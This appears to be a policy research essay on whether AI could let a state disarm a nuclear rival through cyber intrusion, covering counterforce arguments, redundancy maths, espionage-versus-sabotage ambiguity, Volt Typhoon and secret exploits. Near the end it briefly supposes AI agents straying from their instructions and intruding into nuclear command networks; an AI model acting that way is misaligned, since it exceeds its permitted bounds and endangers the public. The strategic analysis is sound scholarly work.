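*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument that a cyberattack could disarm a nuclear-armed state. Govind Pimpale, a former AI evaluations researcher now at a US think tank, lists six things an attacker would have to do at once and acknowledges most of the difficulties.

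| What the attacker must do | How AI might help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a launch on warning | Find software flaws that could confuse or delay the defender | The defender may notice and raise its alert level |
| Find and destroy submarines | Make radar satellites and underwater drones much cheaper | One missed submarine could destroy many cities |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | Analyse images from the same satellites | Tunnels and decoys are quick to build |
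| Destroy missile silos | Make missiles more accurate | Missiles in silos can fire soonest, and their links are the hardest to cut |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Make interceptors much cheaper | Interceptors have cost more than the missiles they stop |
| Accept the human cost | Allow smaller warheads that kill fewer civilians | Leaders have been reluctant to start a nuclear war |

Pimpale thinks these tasks have been possible but too expensive. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses the spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would win the race.

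However, the example requires a hundredfold saving, since a tenfold saving would only bring the two sides level. Pimpale's evidence on costs supports less than a tenfold saving. He cites two rocket companies that spend between 31 and 51 percent of their money on making and launching their products, and the rest on research and administration. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The remaining savings would have to come from production, where he expects cheaper components but offers less evidence.

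In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that a cyberattack could keep a state from launching on warning. The state must detect incoming warheads and fire before they land, so a delay of a few minutes at any step could be enough. He believes AI would help more directly with cyber operations than with any other part of a counterforce strike, because intrusion is almost entirely software and intelligence work. But he also calls a cyberattack the hardest part to guarantee. He thinks warning systems are unlikely to be vulnerable to outright takeover, and he doubts that an attacker could cut every link to the silos of a state that had prepared for it. He thinks only the United States and China could plausibly attempt a counterforce strike, two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

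*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) reports a more far-reaching claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could locate a rival's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. This claim is harder to assess than Pimpale's argument, which relies on technologies that already exist in some form.

### Why sceptics expect retaliation to survive

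Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave the main sceptical reply in an interview published by the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They agree that intrusion is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so locating them more precisely would help an attacker little. But Winter-Levy expects an intrusion mainly to give the attacker time for the rest of the attack, and he sees three obstacles to achieving even that.

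Nuclear-armed states protect their nuclear command networks better than almost any others, with backup links, different kinds of software and AI defenders of their own. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the US military already uses AI in the cybersecurity of its nuclear command system, although nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon for now. An intruder would also probably need to keep its access for a long time, and a victim that discovered the intrusion could take it for the start of a nuclear attack. Rehearsing the attack on the real network would carry the same risk.

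AI may make timing somewhat easier. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), the Washington think tank CNAS describes the need to plan and synchronise cyber operations far in advance as a bottleneck that capable AI could remove. An AI system might revise a plan in minutes if the target changed. The attacker would still not know whether an exploit never tried on the target would work.

Cutting communications would not necessarily prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry the prime minister's letter for this situation. Russia has Perimeter, a Cold War system that Winter-Levy describes as designed to retaliate automatically. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that most accounts instead describe it as passing launch authority to local commanders if the leadership stops responding. Either way, the attacker would still risk retaliation after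 cutting off the leadership. A submarine crew without orders can wait for hours or days, so cutting off a submarine gains the attacker little unless the attacker can also find and sink it.

Missile submarines are still very hard to find, because seawater blocks radar almost completely and the submarines are so quiet that some have collided without hearing each other. Pimpale hopes to detect their surface wakes by radar satellite and their hulls by laser, then follow them with drones. The lasers would need clear weather and would reach only about 200 metres down. Winter-Levy objects that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, that most drones have little endurance, and that a navy could mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine. He cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. The US Navy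 did gain a temporary advantage between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

AI could also help the side that is hiding. A 2019 commentary in War on the Rocks predicted "fog of war machines", automated planners that flood an opponent's sensors with misleading data. Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist at RAND, has developed this argument for several years. He has also argued that even extremely advanced AI may be unable to solve some of the search problems, though Winter-Levy thinks this may go too far. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a study to which Geist contributed, recommends that the US military use AI for deception and cyber resilience, among other things. Low-tech measures such as netting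 over roads and dummy launchers also help, and a state can use them even if its rival has better AI.

The two sides also imagine the attack at different times. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, because mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and few submarines are at sea. Lindsay writes that such an attack "strains credibility", given the costs and risks of war. Leaders would have more reason to consider a disarming strike in a crisis, but it would be harder by then because the launchers would have dispersed and more submarines would have sailed.

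Governments already combine hacking with military force. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so neither could have launched a nuclear strike on the United States if an intrusion had failed.

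The sceptics' argument is weakest if AI advances very quickly. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether one state turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals adapt. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and could respond, but they might not notice if a state suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. Winter-Levy expects testing, military bureaucracy and political caution to slow any attacker down, but he and Lalwani want governments to plan for a sudden jump.

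### Ten systems and one shared flaw

Sceptics' arguments rely heavily on redundancy, but backup systems help much less if they can all fail for the same reason. An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference is.

Suppose a state has ten systems, any one of which could carry a launch order, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of disabling each. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of disabling all ten is about 60 percent (0.95^10), which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives. If all ten systems share one flaw, and the attacker's exploit works on either all of them or none, the chance that any survive falls to 5 percent.

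Average security is the same in both cases, since each system has a 5 percent chance of surviving. The table shows what the owner could gain by improving the systems or by making them less alike.

| Ten systems | Probability of disabling each | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| All share one flaw | 0.95 | 5% |
| All share one flaw, but the exploit is less reliable | 0.90 | 10% |
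| Two unrelated groups of five, with a shared flaw in each | 0.95 | about 10% |
| All independent | 0.95 | about 40% |
| All independent, and each is harder to disable | 0.90 | about 65% |

Splitting the systems into two unrelated groups helps as much as doubling every system's chance of survival. To reach 40 percent with a single shared flaw, the owner would have to make the exploit fail eight times as often. A common processor, operating system or supplier can therefore matter more than the average quality of the defences. The number of systems in a nuclear command network is also a poor guide to its resilience unless one knows what they have in common. The owner may not know, because a shared flaw can be deep inside a component that several contractors bought separately.

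If the ten systems are independent, an attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of disabling each one to be 99 percent sure of disabling them all. Even if the systems share a flaw, the attacker in this example has a one in twenty chance of disabling none of them, and it cannot check the 0.95 probability of success beforehand.

The example is greatly simplified. A surviving link is useful only if it connects someone with launch authority to a working weapon, and a disabled link may work again within an hour. Adding routes for launch orders also gives an attacker more places to send a forged one, which limits how many a state can safely add.

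### Large and small arsenals

An attack that destroyed or disabled 90 percent of Russia's stockpile of about 4,400 warheads would leave about 440, although not all of them would be on long-range missiles. The same percentage loss would leave North Korea, which has about 60 warheads, with about six.

Missile defence makes this difference larger. Pimpale gives the United States 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Against hundreds of warheads, they would stop about 24. Against six warheads, the United States could fire seven interceptors at each, which would give it about a 98 percent chance of stopping them all if every shot were independent. But the shots are probably not independent, because the interceptors can share a flaw, and a decoy that fools one may well fool the rest. North Korea also would not need to reach the United States, since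 its shorter-range missiles threaten Seoul and Tokyo, which those 44 interceptors do not protect.

Lindsay thinks the most dangerous pairing is a small nuclear power with weak cyber defences facing a stronger one that is good at hacking, such as North Korea facing the United States. He puts the United States, Russia and China at moderate risk from one another. A small force is likely to have fewer command posts and kinds of missile, so an attacker has fewer separate problems to solve. A state with a small force can give local commanders the authority to launch, which makes a cyberattack on the leadership less useful but an unauthorised launch more likely.

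A nuclear-armed state's vulnerability to a disarming cyberattack doesn't depend only on the size of its arsenal. Britain has only about 225 warheads, but it always keeps at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea. Because that submarine carries standing orders, an attacker would gain little by hacking London's links to it. Tracking the submarine would be a greater threat, since Britain might have no other armed submarine at sea.

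The number of surviving warheads needed to deter an attack is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal would be nearly pointless, because the remainder would still devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy adds that US policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that takes the second view has more use for an imperfect cyberattack, so the sceptics' argument that an attack must succeed almost perfectly may not restrain every leader equally.

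### Having the capability and believing in it

A state might be able to disarm its rival but never try, because its leaders doubt that the attack would work. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then risk the country's survival on a plan nobody could test. The United States also had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for a few years after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union.

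The opposite case, in which a government wrongly believes that its rival is close to being able to disarm it, may be more likely and does not require the technology to work. A RAND study quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) warned that even a modest improvement in locating missiles could substantially undermine a state's sense of security. Geist, in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), said new AI capabilities "might make people think they're going to lose if they hesitate". An attacker's overconfidence in its own exploit is a separate danger.

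Fear of a disarming strike can do harm years before anyone could carry one out. Pimpale expects worried states to build more warheads, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning. Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI will defeat nuclear arsenals, but expect some states to consider automatic retaliation systems anyway. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else, but say that states which believe it could may have a motive for preventive war. Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is that it can retaliate, the more likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. He adds that militaries are at too early a stage for anyone to test such claims empirically.

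### What evidence would change minds

The sceptics should become more worried if a realistic exercise found the same flaw in several nuclear links that their owner had thought were independent. They should also worry if AI agents could reliably disable an unfamiliar, well-monitored replica of a command network at a set time on the first attempt, or if a navy could follow all of a rival's missile submarines for weeks, which would be much stronger evidence than occasional detections.

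Those who share Pimpale's concern should worry less if AI took over most engineering work and satellites and interceptors still did not get much cheaper. Their argument would also be weaker if cheap decoys repeatedly defeated AI trackers in exercises, or if independent tests showed that a launch order could still get through after attackers had disabled every computer of a given type.

Outsiders can track only some of these developments. Satellite launches and interceptor budgets are largely public, so other governments should have some warning if a state begins building what Pimpale describes. Tests of nuclear command links, however, are secret, and a government that found a common flaw in its own links would have strong reason to hide it.

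## Telling espionage from preparation for attack

A government that found an intruder in its nuclear command network would not know what the intruder meant to do there, because spies and saboteurs start with much the same work. Both find a way in, map the network and try to stay unnoticed.

### One foothold, two purposes

Militaries call the groundwork for a cyberattack "operational preparation of the environment". Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, explain that powerful cyberattacks usually need it because attackers have to study the target network from the inside and fit their code to it. An army can build and test a missile at home, but it has to do much of the work on a cyber weapon inside the enemy's computers, where the enemy may find it. The Pentagon's 2010 definition of this groundwork covers learning how a system is set up and securing future access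 to it, but only when the purpose isn't to gather intelligence. Whether an intrusion fits the definition therefore depends on the intruder's plans, which the victim can't see.

An intruder's plans can change. There is some evidence that the hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 began by spying and only later decided to attack. A 2013 Chinese military textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*, describes cyber surveillance and cyberattack as technically almost identical, and claims that an operator can "just press a key" to switch from one to the other.

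That exaggerates how easy the switch is. Someone secretly copying traffic on a cable can't necessarily change it, and an account that can read files may not have permission to alter them. Even an intruder with full control needs time to work out how to cause a useful effect. But the victim usually can't tell how much of that work the intruder has already done.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened, and the second responds in ways that leave both less safe. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) applies this idea to hacking. A state that wants the option of a cyberattack has to break into its rival's networks in advance. A state that only wants to defend itself also has a reason to break in, because it can learn what its rival's hackers are planning. The victim can't tell these motives apart and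 may assume the worst, so two states that mean each other no harm could still hack and alarm each other.

Buchanan gives an example from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA traced a group of Chinese hackers to five of the computers they worked from, broke in, and obtained their tools and a list of future targets. American defenders could use the tools and the list to block the group's next operations. But a Chinese official who discovered the break-in would have seen only American hackers inside Chinese computers.

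Some specialists doubt that the dilemma is as dangerous as Buchanan suggests. In Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), a set of reviews of his book, Jon Lindsay argues that states use cyberspace to compete without fighting, and that leaders who understand the dilemma may be less likely to fall into it. Nina Kollars points out that a victim often can't tell whether a hacker works for a government, and so might hesitate to retaliate.

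### Why states spy on nuclear command

Some spying on nuclear forces can make war less likely. Nuclear-armed rivals each want to know at all times whether the other is preparing to launch. If a government can see that its rival's missile crews are following their normal routine, it has less reason to fear a surprise attack. Satellites in low orbit can't watch one place continuously, but an intruder in a command network might be able to. Lindsay adds that a state might probe a rival's command system to confirm that its deterrent works, which he thinks would usually be stabilising.

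The same information could help the spy's government plan a first strike. A report that mobile missile launchers are still in their garrisons is reassuring, but it also reveals where to aim. Spying also reassures only the side doing it, and the other side may become more fearful if it finds out.

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, examines that possibility in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), an article in the journal *Daedalus*. He describes three ways in which a state could wrongly conclude that a rival was attacking its nuclear deterrent:

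- It could mistake espionage for an attack.
- Malware aimed at its conventional forces could spread by accident into its nuclear systems.
- It could find a third country's malware and blame the rival it was already confronting.

In all three cases, the state that carried out the intrusion might have considered it fairly harmless.

Acton thinks a victim that detected espionage would have two worries. The first is that the stolen data could guide a strike on its forces. It would have this worry even if it were certain that the intruder had only read data. A state seldom learns whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite, but finding an intruder in its network proves that some of its defences have failed. States can reduce the danger by not collecting the most sensitive data. For example, only the crew of a US missile submarine knows its location during a patrol.

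The intruder may also be preparing to disable something. Working out what a piece of malware can do takes time, and in a crisis leaders may have to decide how to respond before the analysts finish. Even if the malware only copies files, the intruder could install more harmful malware through the same vulnerability until engineers find and fix it.

How a state reacts to an intrusion would depend on how secure it already feels. China and Russia both worry that the United States wants to be able to disarm them, so Acton expects them to see an American intrusion as part of that effort. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but it might mistake a Russian or Chinese intrusion for a prelude to nuclear use. Acton adds that a state could raise a false alarm without any intrusion. If leaders believe a good cyberattack would be invisible, they may blame a rival when an old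 component fails, and the operators responsible for the component would have a motive to encourage them.

### Clues to intent

Investigators are not helpless. The table draws mainly on clues that Acton and Buchanan and Cunningham discuss.

| Clue | What it may suggest | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Location | An intruder in the controls of a power station has little to read there and may plan to disrupt it | A nuclear command network is worth both reading and disabling |
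| Tools | Custom code for one type of equipment points to an attack | Intruders can work with the administrators' own software, which suits either purpose |
| Payload | Code that can erase or alter data points to an attack | Analysis is slow, and the intruder can add a new payload later |
| Timing | An intruder who arrives during a crisis may want to affect its outcome | Spies also have most to learn during a crisis |
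| Activity | A burst of messages to hidden code may mean that an attack is near | Ordinary intelligence collection can cause the same burst |

The timing of an intrusion is particularly hard to interpret. Buchanan and Cunningham think that a state that began preparing a complex cyberattack after a crisis had started would almost certainly be too late. By that reasoning, an intruder who arrived last week is more likely to be a spy than one who arrived three years ago, but a frightened leader could easily conclude the opposite.

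The intruder can do little to clarify its intentions. A government that admitted to being in a rival's network would lose its access. If it promised to do nothing more than gather information, the rival would have no reason to believe it, since the intruder could change its purpose the next day.

### How prior belief decides the verdict

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change someone's mind. The odds of one explanation over another after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

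The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose investigators find a trace that 60 percent of attack preparations leave, but only 20 percent of espionage operations do, which gives a likelihood ratio of three. Suppose also that in calm times, officials believe 2 percent of intrusions like this one are preparations for attack. Out of 1,000 such intrusions, 20 would be attack preparations, and 12 of those would leave the trace. The other 980 would be espionage, and 196 of those would leave it. An intrusion with the trace therefore has a 12 in 208 chance, or about 6 percent, of being attack preparation.

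In a crisis, the same officials might start from a 40 percent chance that an intrusion is preparation for attack. In that case, 240 attack preparations and 120 espionage operations would leave the trace, so finding it would raise that chance to about 67 percent.

| What investigators find | Calm-time belief in attack preparation | Crisis belief in attack preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% | 40% |
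| Traces equally likely under both explanations | 2% | 40% |
| Traces three times likelier under attack preparation | about 6% | about 67% |
| Traces three times likelier under espionage | under 1% | about 18% |

If espionage and preparation for attack leave the same traces, finding those traces gives officials no reason to change their beliefs about which one they face. If the traces are somewhat informative, as in the third row, the same evidence could lead to a diplomatic protest in one month and a military alert in another, depending on what officials already believed. To lower the probability they assign to attack preparation during a crisis to 6 percent, the evidence would have to be about ten times more likely under espionage than under attack preparation.

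One mistake leaders could make with these figures is to count the crisis twice. They start from 40 percent because of the crisis, so finding the intrusion during the crisis shouldn't count as further evidence of an attack. Defenders search harder when they expect trouble, as Buchanan and Cunningham note, so they are more likely to find intruders who have been there for years.

The other mistake is to confuse preparation with a decision to attack. Militaries prepare many options that they never use, so a 67 percent chance that a rival has prepared a cyberattack should not be read as the chance that it will carry one out. The example also treats espionage and attack preparation as mutually exclusive, but an intruder may well be doing both.

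Buchanan and Cunningham describe other reasons why leaders might assume an intrusion is preparation for an attack. The specialists who regard such intrusions as routine may be absent when senior officials learn of one. Emotions could make leaders more cautious or less, because frightened people tend to avoid risks and angry people tend to take them.

### Volt Typhoon

The best documented dispute over an intruder's purpose concerns Volt Typhoon, Western investigators' name for a hacking group they link to the Chinese state. The group has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with major US military bases.

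Investigators became confident about the campaign's purpose only gradually. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates its start to mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said they had "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure.

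CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* gives the agencies' reasons. The hackers' choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. After stealing passwords they did little except explore the network, and security companies had not seen them take other data. They returned to the same victims for years to keep the stolen passwords current, and had kept access to some networks for at least five years. In one case they reached an industrial control system and could have moved to a second. According to the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024), this was part of a wider Chinese shift from espionage towards preparing disruptive attacks.

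China has usually denied responsibility for the intrusions. The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks* says it tends to blame criminal groups or dismiss the claims as exaggerated. But in December 2024, Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva reportedly linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, described their remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. The newspaper's sources were anonymous.

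SecurityWeek reports that US officials left the meeting believing that China wanted to scare the United States away from getting involved. Intimidation would be a third purpose, and it would need the victim to find at least some of the intrusions. The group's later behaviour fits that explanation poorly. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, describes how it hid behind chains of hijacked routers and other devices that it could rebuild in under two minutes. The researchers who found these chains have notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors. Hiding in this way would suit either espionage or preparation for sabotage.

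The agencies' judgement seems well founded, because a spy would learn little from a small water utility. This was their best clue, but it would be much weaker in a nuclear network, where almost everything is worth reading. The investigators also had time and many victims to compare. Nearly nine months passed between Microsoft's medium-confidence assessment and the government's high-confidence one.

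No public evidence shows that Volt Typhoon has reached nuclear command. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say the campaign affected Energy Department facilities. The department includes the warhead agency, which other hackers have breached twice, but it also runs many sites that have nothing to do with weapons.

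### Does the peaceful record cover a crisis?

States have spied on one another's nuclear forces since the start of the Cold War, and no discovery of this spying has led to nuclear war. Research on cyber operations is also somewhat reassuring. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* cites decades of studies finding that digital conflict typically does not escalate. In survey experiments, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Buchanan and Cunningham found similar views in China, where *Science of Military Strategy* rates the chance that cyber reconnaissance will cause a crisis or war as "not high".

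The Volt Typhoon case supports the sceptics. The US government was highly confident that a nuclear-armed rival was preparing to attack its infrastructure, but it responded without force, using public warnings, diplomacy and a court-approved operation against devices the group had hijacked.

The known cases involving military networks or nuclear command are less reassuring when one looks at the circumstances.

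| Discovery | Response | Difference from the feared case |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union learned of a secret US programme against its nuclear command, probably CANOPY WING | It changed its communications protocols | A human spy revealed the programme; nobody found an intruder in a network |
| In February 1998 the United States found hackers in military networks while preparing to bomb Iraq | Officials at first assumed that Iraq was responsible; the culprits were teenagers | Iraq had no nuclear weapons |
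| In 1998 and 1999 the United States found Russian hackers in unclassified networks | It hacked back to learn more | There was no military crisis with Russia |

The Soviet case, which Lindsay (2020) recounts in *Digital Strangelove*, is probably the best evidence for the sceptics, because the threat was to nuclear command and the response was a technical repair. The Iraq case shows how easily officials can blame the opponent they already have in mind. A senior official later called the Russian intrusions part of a "cyber war", so some leaders saw them as more than spying.

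None of these governments found a nuclear-armed opponent inside its nuclear command network during a military crisis. Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020 that the United States had had no such crisis with China or Russia since those countries built up their cyber forces in the mid-2000s. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has since made relations with Washington much tenser, but no such case has become public. The peaceful record is therefore good evidence about intrusions found in calm times but weak evidence about one found in a crisis. Lonergan, a prominent sceptic, argues in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that cyber operations rarely escalate, but accepts that they might where conventional and nuclear capabilities depend on each other.

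It also matters whether governments take the danger seriously. A 2012 directive by President Obama required his approval for any cyber operation likely to have serious consequences, even if its aim was to gather intelligence. In 2018 the Trump administration gave the military more freedom to conduct cyber operations. Buchanan and Cunningham found that Chinese military writers recognised how alike spying and attack preparation look, but did not discuss how a frightened victim might react. They worry that the United States and China could both enter a crisis confident that nobody would misread their intrusions. Their Chinese sources, however, were few and mostly several years old.

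### What AI changes

AI will probably increase the number of intrusions by making them easier to carry out. If most of the additional intrusions are espionage or crime, a government should become less inclined to see any single one as preparation for an attack. But it would also have more intrusions to find in a crisis, any one of which could alarm its leaders.

AI also adds new possible culprits, including states with few skilled hackers and even AI agents that stray from their instructions. Acton noted in 2020 that China, Russia and North Korea all had reasons to try to penetrate US nuclear systems. In a confrontation with China, American officials might find an intrusion by North Korea, or by a stray agent, and have only days to identify its source.

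AI may blur the distinction most by speeding up attack preparation. A victim who finds a new intruder can reasonably hope that nothing is ready yet if a complex attack takes a year to prepare, but if AI cuts that to a week, an intruder who arrives during a crisis is much more worrying. States might then have less need to plant footholds in peacetime, which would be an improvement, but more reason to break in during a crisis, when an intrusion is most dangerous. This is still speculation for nuclear command, since AI has shown much more skill at finding flaws than at producing a timed effect in an isolated network.

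AI should also help investigators, because its ability to analyse programs without their source code could shorten the delay that worries Acton. It would help less against a group like Volt Typhoon, which rarely uses malware once it is inside a network and relies mostly on the victim's own software. Analysing code also cannot show what a foreign leader will decide to do with it.

AI could also search old logs for intruders that human analysts missed. If a government first ran such a search during a crisis, it might uncover several years' worth of footholds within hours. Searching in calm times would be safer because officials would be more likely to assume an intruder was spying and would have time to check.

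## Secret cyber capabilities and nuclear bargaining

An intrusion that nobody discovers could also help cause a nuclear war. Much of the debate is about leaders who panic when they learn that their command system is failing. Gartzke and Lindsay think leaders who don't know it is failing are the greater danger, because they will take risks while relying on a deterrent that may no longer work.

### Why exploits make poor threats

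Most weapons lose some of their value once an enemy knows about them, because the enemy can prepare, but nuclear missiles lose very little. Even a rival who knows how many there are cannot count on stopping every one, and a single missile could destroy a capital city. The Soviet Union was a secretive state, yet it paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its missile and submarine bases.

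Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this openness helped keep the peace. They draw on a theory in which wars happen because the two sides expect different results. If both expected the same result, they could usually agree on a settlement that reflected it and avoid the damage of fighting. Nuclear weapons leave little room for disagreement about the result, since each side can see that a war would be a disaster.

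A cyber exploit usually works only while it stays hidden. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but patches against it appeared within weeks of its discovery.

A government that wanted to threaten a rival with an exploit would have to prove that it had one. Enough detail to convince the rival would also let it fix the vulnerability, while a vague threat would sound the same as a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Other military secrets can cause a milder version of it. In 1941 Japan could not use its plan to attack Pearl Harbor as a bargaining threat, because the US Navy would have dispersed its ships once it learned of the plan.

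Suppose state A has secretly found a way to block state B's launch orders, and the two then clash over an island. A's leaders think B probably can't retaliate, so they see no need to back down. B's leaders believe their missiles work and expect A to give way. A could correct them by revealing the exploit, but B would then repair its system. Each side raises the stakes and waits for the other to yield. If neither does, A has a strong incentive to strike while the exploit still works.

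Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and ranks this one as the most dangerous. Most of the others involve panic, a misread signal or a mistake, so calmer leaders might avoid war. In this one, two clear-headed governments could still end up fighting. He adds that all 21 are very unlikely.

Allies could make matters worse. One of B's allies might provoke A, relying on protection that B can no longer provide. A's own allies might be alarmed that A is taking risks for reasons it can't explain to them.

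### Would the secret change anyone's behaviour?

The argument depends on A's leaders trusting the exploit and B's leaders not suspecting it. Either assumption could be wrong. A president might distrust an exploit that nobody could test on the real target. Lindsay also notes that governments restrict knowledge of these programmes to very few people. An exploit can't embolden the officials handling a crisis if they don't know about it.

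B's leaders may suspect that an intruder has compromised their system. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that every nuclear power has to consider this possibility, and that doing so could make it more careful. They still expect states to underestimate the problem and keep relying on an impaired deterrent.

States can also reveal that they have a capability without revealing how it works. During the Cold War, the United States let the Soviet Union know that it could sink missile submarines but kept the important details secret. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when someone could duplicate it and when the rival may struggle to counter it. Most exploits do poorly on the second condition because a rival can counter them with a simple patch. Malicious hardware buried deep in a system might be an exception, since a victim who knew about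 it could still need a long time to remove it.

### Conducting, detecting and repairing intrusions

The danger of a secret exploit depends on whether the attacker can break in, whether the target notices, and whether the target can repair its system in time. The table simplifies Gartzke and Lindsay's analysis of a crisis in which each side tries to make the other back down. The middle column covers false alarms, in which the target mistakenly believes it has found an intrusion.

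| What the target finds | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence works normally | Both sides may stand firm, with a high risk of war |
| An intrusion it can't repair | It may make needless concessions, or use its weapons for fear of losing them | It may make concessions, or use its weapons for fear of losing them |
| An intrusion it repairs | Mistrust grows over a threat that never existed | The old balance returns, but mistrust grows |

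Discovering an exploit can therefore give the target a reason to compromise, because it learns that it is weaker than it thought. An attacker might even reveal an exploit on purpose if the target can't fix the vulnerability quickly. But the target could go back on any concession once it had done so.

Gartzke and Lindsay place the United States and Russia closest to the top of the middle column, because each is good enough at defence to discourage the other from attempting an intrusion. The United States and North Korea may belong in the top right, because American hackers could plausibly enter North Korean systems unnoticed, and North Korea might go to the brink of war believing that its weapons still worked. China is more likely to notice an American intrusion, so a crisis with China is more likely to involve the lower rows.

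A secret exploit would limit the damage the stronger state suffered if deterrence failed, but having the exploit makes deterrence more likely to fail.

### CANOPY WING and North Korea's missiles

CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme against Soviet command, is the nearest historical example. The documents mention blocking communications, faking orders, short-circuiting equipment with carbon-fibre particles, using precision weapons against command bunkers, and using Radio Free Europe's transmitters for interference.

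Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the programme would have accompanied a first strike. Cutting communications alone would have achieved little, because the Soviets would have restored them and expected an attack. The repairs would also have outdated much of the American intelligence. The operation could have worked only once, so it was useful for fighting a war but not for threatening one.

The evidence for this programme is thin. Gartzke and Lindsay take the details from a 2014 article by Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, about the East German documents, which allegedly came from a NATO source. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, written with Schaefer and Jones, Fischer notes that most files of East Germany's foreign intelligence service did not survive until German unification, so historians have few ways to check the story. Nothing in the story shows that American leaders took bigger risks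 because of the programme.

Soviet leaders in this period were not falsely confident either. Schaefer and colleagues describe a leadership that grew more nervous after 1979 about a surprise nuclear attack, and Soviet and East German intelligence eventually watched for 292 possible signs of one. Gartzke and Lindsay's argument depends on a target that trusts its deterrent too much, but Soviet leaders seem to have trusted theirs too little.

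In a second, more recent example, Anchorage Daily News' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that in 2014 President Obama ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean missile tests. The attacks were meant to sabotage the tests in their opening seconds. Many rockets soon exploded, veered off course or fell into the sea. Supporters believed the effort had delayed a North Korean threat to American cities by several years, but other experts were increasingly sceptical.

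AFP's *Obama launched cyberwar to sabotage NKorea missile program* (2017) says that the newspaper relied on interviews with officials and obscure public records, and that the effort had failed to make significant gains. New missiles often fail without sabotage, so failures after the order don't show that the order caused them. In July 2017, four months after the story appeared, North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile.

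Sabotaging a test is also much easier than stopping a retaliatory strike. A test usually involves one missile in peacetime, and an attacker who fails can try again. The report concerns missiles, not the command network, so it is at best indirect evidence that the United States could block North Korean launch orders.

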